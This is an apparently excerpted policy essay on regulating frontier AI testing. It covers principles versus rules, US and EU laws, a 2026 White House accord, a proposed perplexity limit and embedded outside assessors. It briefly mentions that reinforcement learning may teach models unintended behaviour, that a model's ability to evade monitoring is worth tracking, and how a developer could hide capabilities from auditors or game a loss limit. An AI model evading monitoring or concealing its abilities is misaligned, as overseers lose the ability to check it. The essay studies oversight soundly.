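Under the proposal, a legislature would set a broad requirement, such as that developers reduce the risks from their systems "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent third parties would then examine what each developer had done. Before release, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would urgently hire people able to judge a safety case without relying on the companies.

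The close oversight is essential because without it the proposal would create a legal duty about as vague as "credit models should be fair", and the simple cost model predicts little testing when nobody checks.

Some requirements can be more specific than others. Schuett and colleagues think rules on reporting can already be quite specific, because governments broadly know what information they need, many developers already publish model cards, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information. They want requirements for model evaluations to stay "rather abstract for now". The vaguest version they describe would require adequate methods for testing a system's properties. A slightly more specific one would name the kinds of capability to test, involve independent third parties, and require the results to inform release decisions. The most specific would prescribe a detailed testing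 regime.

They would keep testing requirements abstract in voluntary standards, including NIST's guidance, as well as in law. Their main reason is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capabilities, for example by giving it tools or training it further. The best technique can differ between models, and a developer's own staff usually know their model best. Suppose a rule prescribes a hacking test with a standard set of tools, and a model completes 20 per cent of the tasks, but the developer's engineers could raise that to 60 per cent with tools built for the model. A company that followed the rule exactly would report 20 per cent and have no reason to check whether the model could do better.

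### Do the assumptions still hold?

The proposal depends on seven assumptions about frontier AI. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is in doubt. The table gives a rough assessment of each assumption.

| Assumption | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Holds, especially the speed |
| Many safety practices are still new | Holds for tests, less so for reporting |
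| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly holds |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Better supported than in 2024 |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Probably holds, though they now receive more information |
| Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules | Largely untested |
| Developers can handle legal uncertainty | Holds for the largest |

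The history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers once routinely used to compare models, shows the speed of change. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. If a 2020 rule had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 85 per cent, it would have applied to GPT-4 and nearly every leading model since, whether or not they were dangerous.

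Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. Developers justify a release partly by showing that a model can't do certain harmful things, but a test can show this only while models still fail it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that few such tests are left. Developers could instead measure models on unsolved problems, but a regulator would struggle to set a pass mark for those in advance.

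Reporting has matured faster than testing. The STREAM criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests are specific enough for outsiders to score a system card against them. Outsiders have also contributed to testing. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed MASK, the honesty test that xAI used for its limit. Developers still have the most money, computing power and access to models, so they probably remain the main source of new methods.

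Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, and similar retreats by its competitors, support the assumption about incentives. However, companies sometimes accept a disadvantage to support shared safety work. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of its models in November 2026, he acknowledged that the measurements give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether poor incentives are a reason to prefer principles or rules, because companies may interpret a principle in their own interest but may also game a rule.

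The proposal relies heavily on regulators judging companies' practices well, and this assumption has the least evidence. Regulators would have to settle disputes like the one over whether OpenAI's framework required more safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, on which no official ruling seems to have appeared. Australia's nursing home inspectors judged broad standards consistently, while New York City's officials, applying a precise rule, missed most of the problems that state auditors found. Judging a developer's test is probably easier than designing one, but an official who couldn't design a good test may also fail to recognise a bad one.

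The largest developers can afford lawyers to deal with legal uncertainty, but smaller ones may not be able to, which is one reason to limit a demanding regime to big companies.

### The case for detailed rules now

The best argument for detailed rules is that the leading developers already know how to test, so vague wording mainly gives them room to reinterpret the results. Precise wording makes a breach visible. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty at an acceptable level, its critics would have had no limit to compare Grok Code Fast 1's score against.

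Waiting also has risks. Schuett and colleagues expect the approach to become more rule-based as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise, but they set no date for this and give no way to tell when it has happened. Companies that benefit from vague wording could keep arguing that the science isn't ready. Colorado's insurance regulator spent years on a test for bias in life insurance without finalising it, even though that problem is much older than AI agents that can hack.

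The history of nuclear power is a warning about detailed rules. American regulators began with such rules for power plants. Schuett and colleagues describe how the regulator moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Those early regulators knew more than the industry did because the US military had developed the technology first, whereas AI regulators would be writing rules from a much weaker position.

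A rule can be precise without naming a benchmark, however. A legislature could require developers to:

- finish dangerous-capability tests before staff start using a new model widely
- identify the exact version they tested
- report the tools and the number of attempts they allowed
- record, before each test, what score would delay a release

Two honest people could agree on whether a developer had done these things, and none of the four would have gone out of date between GPT-3 and GPT-4.1. The developer could still use its best elicitation techniques, but it could also choose an easy test or a generous limit, so someone competent would have to review those choices.

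### The case for light mandates or none

Opponents of mandates can point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind built large testing programmes without being legally required to. If the science of testing is immature, a mandate may make companies spend money on tests that reveal little, and reassure the public without good reason. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing and yearly outside audits. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and Newsom thought it could create a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

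Companies also object to legal uncertainty. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Uncertainty is a more natural objection to vague requirements than to precise ones, though a company can reasonably dislike both.

Cost is a good reason to exempt small companies. A testing programme that costs $5 million a year would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but all the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million.

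The case against mandates is weaker for disclosure than for testing, because the government can require developers to publish results without knowing which test is best. Developers also have commercial reasons to find out what their models can do, but fewer reasons to publish a bad result or delay a launch because of one. For example, the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments reported capabilities much more often than safety evaluations.

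### What the current laws and agreements require

The main laws and agreements on frontier AI mostly follow the pattern Schuett and colleagues recommended. They are more specific about reports and deadlines than about tests.

| Instrument | What it requires on tests | Binding force | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Medium: state-of-the-art evaluations for four named risks, no pass marks | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Reports to the EU's AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions |
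| California's SB 53 | Low: developer describes its own tests and thresholds | Legal duty since January 2026 | State officials and whistleblowers; no compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Low: similar to California's | Legal duty from January 2027 | State officials; no compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Low: similar to California's | Legal duty from January 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
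| White House accord (2026) | Very low: no test in the published deadlines | Voluntary | Auditor that the company hires; board committee |

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can show it has complied. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists possible methods, such as red-teaming and human uplift studies, but the company chooses among them and decides how much risk is acceptable. The code is much more exact about reporting serious incidents, with deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. Companies may refuse to sign the code but must still obey the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them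 up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law makes a developer's own promises enforceable. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model. It can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the framework has to cover how the developer sets its own.

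This gives companies a reason to make vague commitments. A developer that promises "appropriate" evaluations can almost never clearly break its promise, unlike one that promises not to release a model scoring above 50 per cent on a named test. Regulators could counteract this by asking why a framework contains no numbers or by requiring a minimum level of detail.

New York's law uses the same revenue threshold but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline means the state learns of a problem sooner, but it doesn't affect which tests a developer runs beforehand. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an auditor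 needs a standard to check a company against. If a framework promises "appropriate" evaluations, even a careful auditor may be able to confirm little more than that the company ran some evaluation.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The pledges are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". "Morally binding" means that no court will enforce the pledges, though the accord leaves room for legislation later.

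The original accord set no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

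These deadlines are a small natural experiment in whether specificity helps, because the accord gained dates while remaining voluntary. If all six companies hire an auditor on time, that will be some evidence that a precise date helps, although the companies also know that the White House is watching. It will be poor evidence about testing, because a company can sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December without running any new tests, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

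Some auditors want firmer rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord's provision for independent assessments. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from cheaper rivals who don't. Both auditors work for firms that sell audits and could gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Their worry is still plausible, because a company that can choose any auditor and any standard has an incentive to choose easy ones.

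### A numerical limit and its problems

Some developers have proposed a far more precise expectation than any of these instruments contain. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They could then agree on limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure.

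A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and gives a probability to each possible next one. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. It predicts about as well as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 in this example. "Pretraining loss" is the loss after the first stage of training, when the model learns from a huge amount of text. In the later stage of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well.

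Perplexity is a useful yardstick partly because it gives a single number. It has also stayed informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so other companies could not repeat the test. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

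Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most important is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

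In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated this gap for models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by roughly half at most. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply exactly to those models, because companies facing a limit would put more effort into the later stage of training.

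Kaplan is also concerned about that shift because he thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to teach models to behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable the model is otherwise. An auditor would spot that immediately, but a change in how a model divides text into tokens is harder to judge. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 60. If it divides the passage into 120 tokens, its average loss is 0.5, and if it divides the same passage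 into 100 longer tokens, the average is 0.6. If models with an average loss below 0.55 were considered too capable to release, the first version would be barred and the second would comply. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but a company might have an honest reason for some other change that also makes the loss look worse.

The numerical limit still requires judgement. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover abilities that a developer has hidden. Someone would also have to decide when a change counts as gaming, which is a question of principle, and Pachocki's proposal does not specify who. The milestone for raising the limit, a better ability to understand and monitor AI, is much vaguer than the limit.

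In Diver's terms, perplexity is fairly transparent but not very congruent with the aim. Pachocki acknowledges some of this, including that the metric is far removed from practical safety evaluations. Readers can't tell from a low perplexity whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but each requires many more choices about how to test.

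Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm, though they worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while it was in force and then improve their models very quickly once it was lifted or someone broke it. They still expect a temporary slowdown to be worthwhile, and think companies could amend an imperfect standard as its faults appeared. Their argument is reasonable if the limit is one measure among several, but it would be risky to let a company that stayed within the limit skip other tests.

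### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a company with access to its staff, systems and records. The assessor can verify the company's testing without a government having to choose the tests in advance. They can ask when a test took place, which version of the model it covered, and whether engineers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Because the assessor sees unpublished results, a company would find it harder to drop a test that went badly.

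Anthropic had already set out a plan for this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Outside evaluators would have access comparable to its internal risk teams', verify its safety practices and report incidents. In October 2026 the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

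OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

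| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within an agreed scope |
| Company's control over reports | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions of confidential information; can request delays |

These terms are clearly better than letting a company write its own system card and choose what to quote from outside testers. Under them, an assessor in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could have examined OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy and told the public whether that conclusion was reasonable, without revealing trade secrets.

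The comparison with bank examiners is too generous in one respect, because examiners have legal powers and a bank can't dismiss them. The AI companies invited their assessors and could decline to renew the arrangement, so an assessor that wants to stay has some reason to be tactful. The announced terms also don't give assessors the power to stop a release. METR's role at both companies should help it compare their practices, but it also makes much of the outside scrutiny depend on one small organisation.

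Restrictions on publication matter most when models change quickly. If a company releases a new model every three months and an assessor's report appears four months after the test, the report describes a model the company has already replaced. Redactions can be legitimate, since a full account of a biological test could help someone make a weapon. An assessor could make redactions less harmful by stating how much the company removed and whether it would change the conclusions.

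Schuett and colleagues suggested putting regulators in developers' offices, but these assessors come from private organisations. A legislature could close part of that gap, without choosing a benchmark, by passing a law that guarantees the assessors access, protects them from dismissal over a critical report, and lets them send the unredacted version to a regulator.
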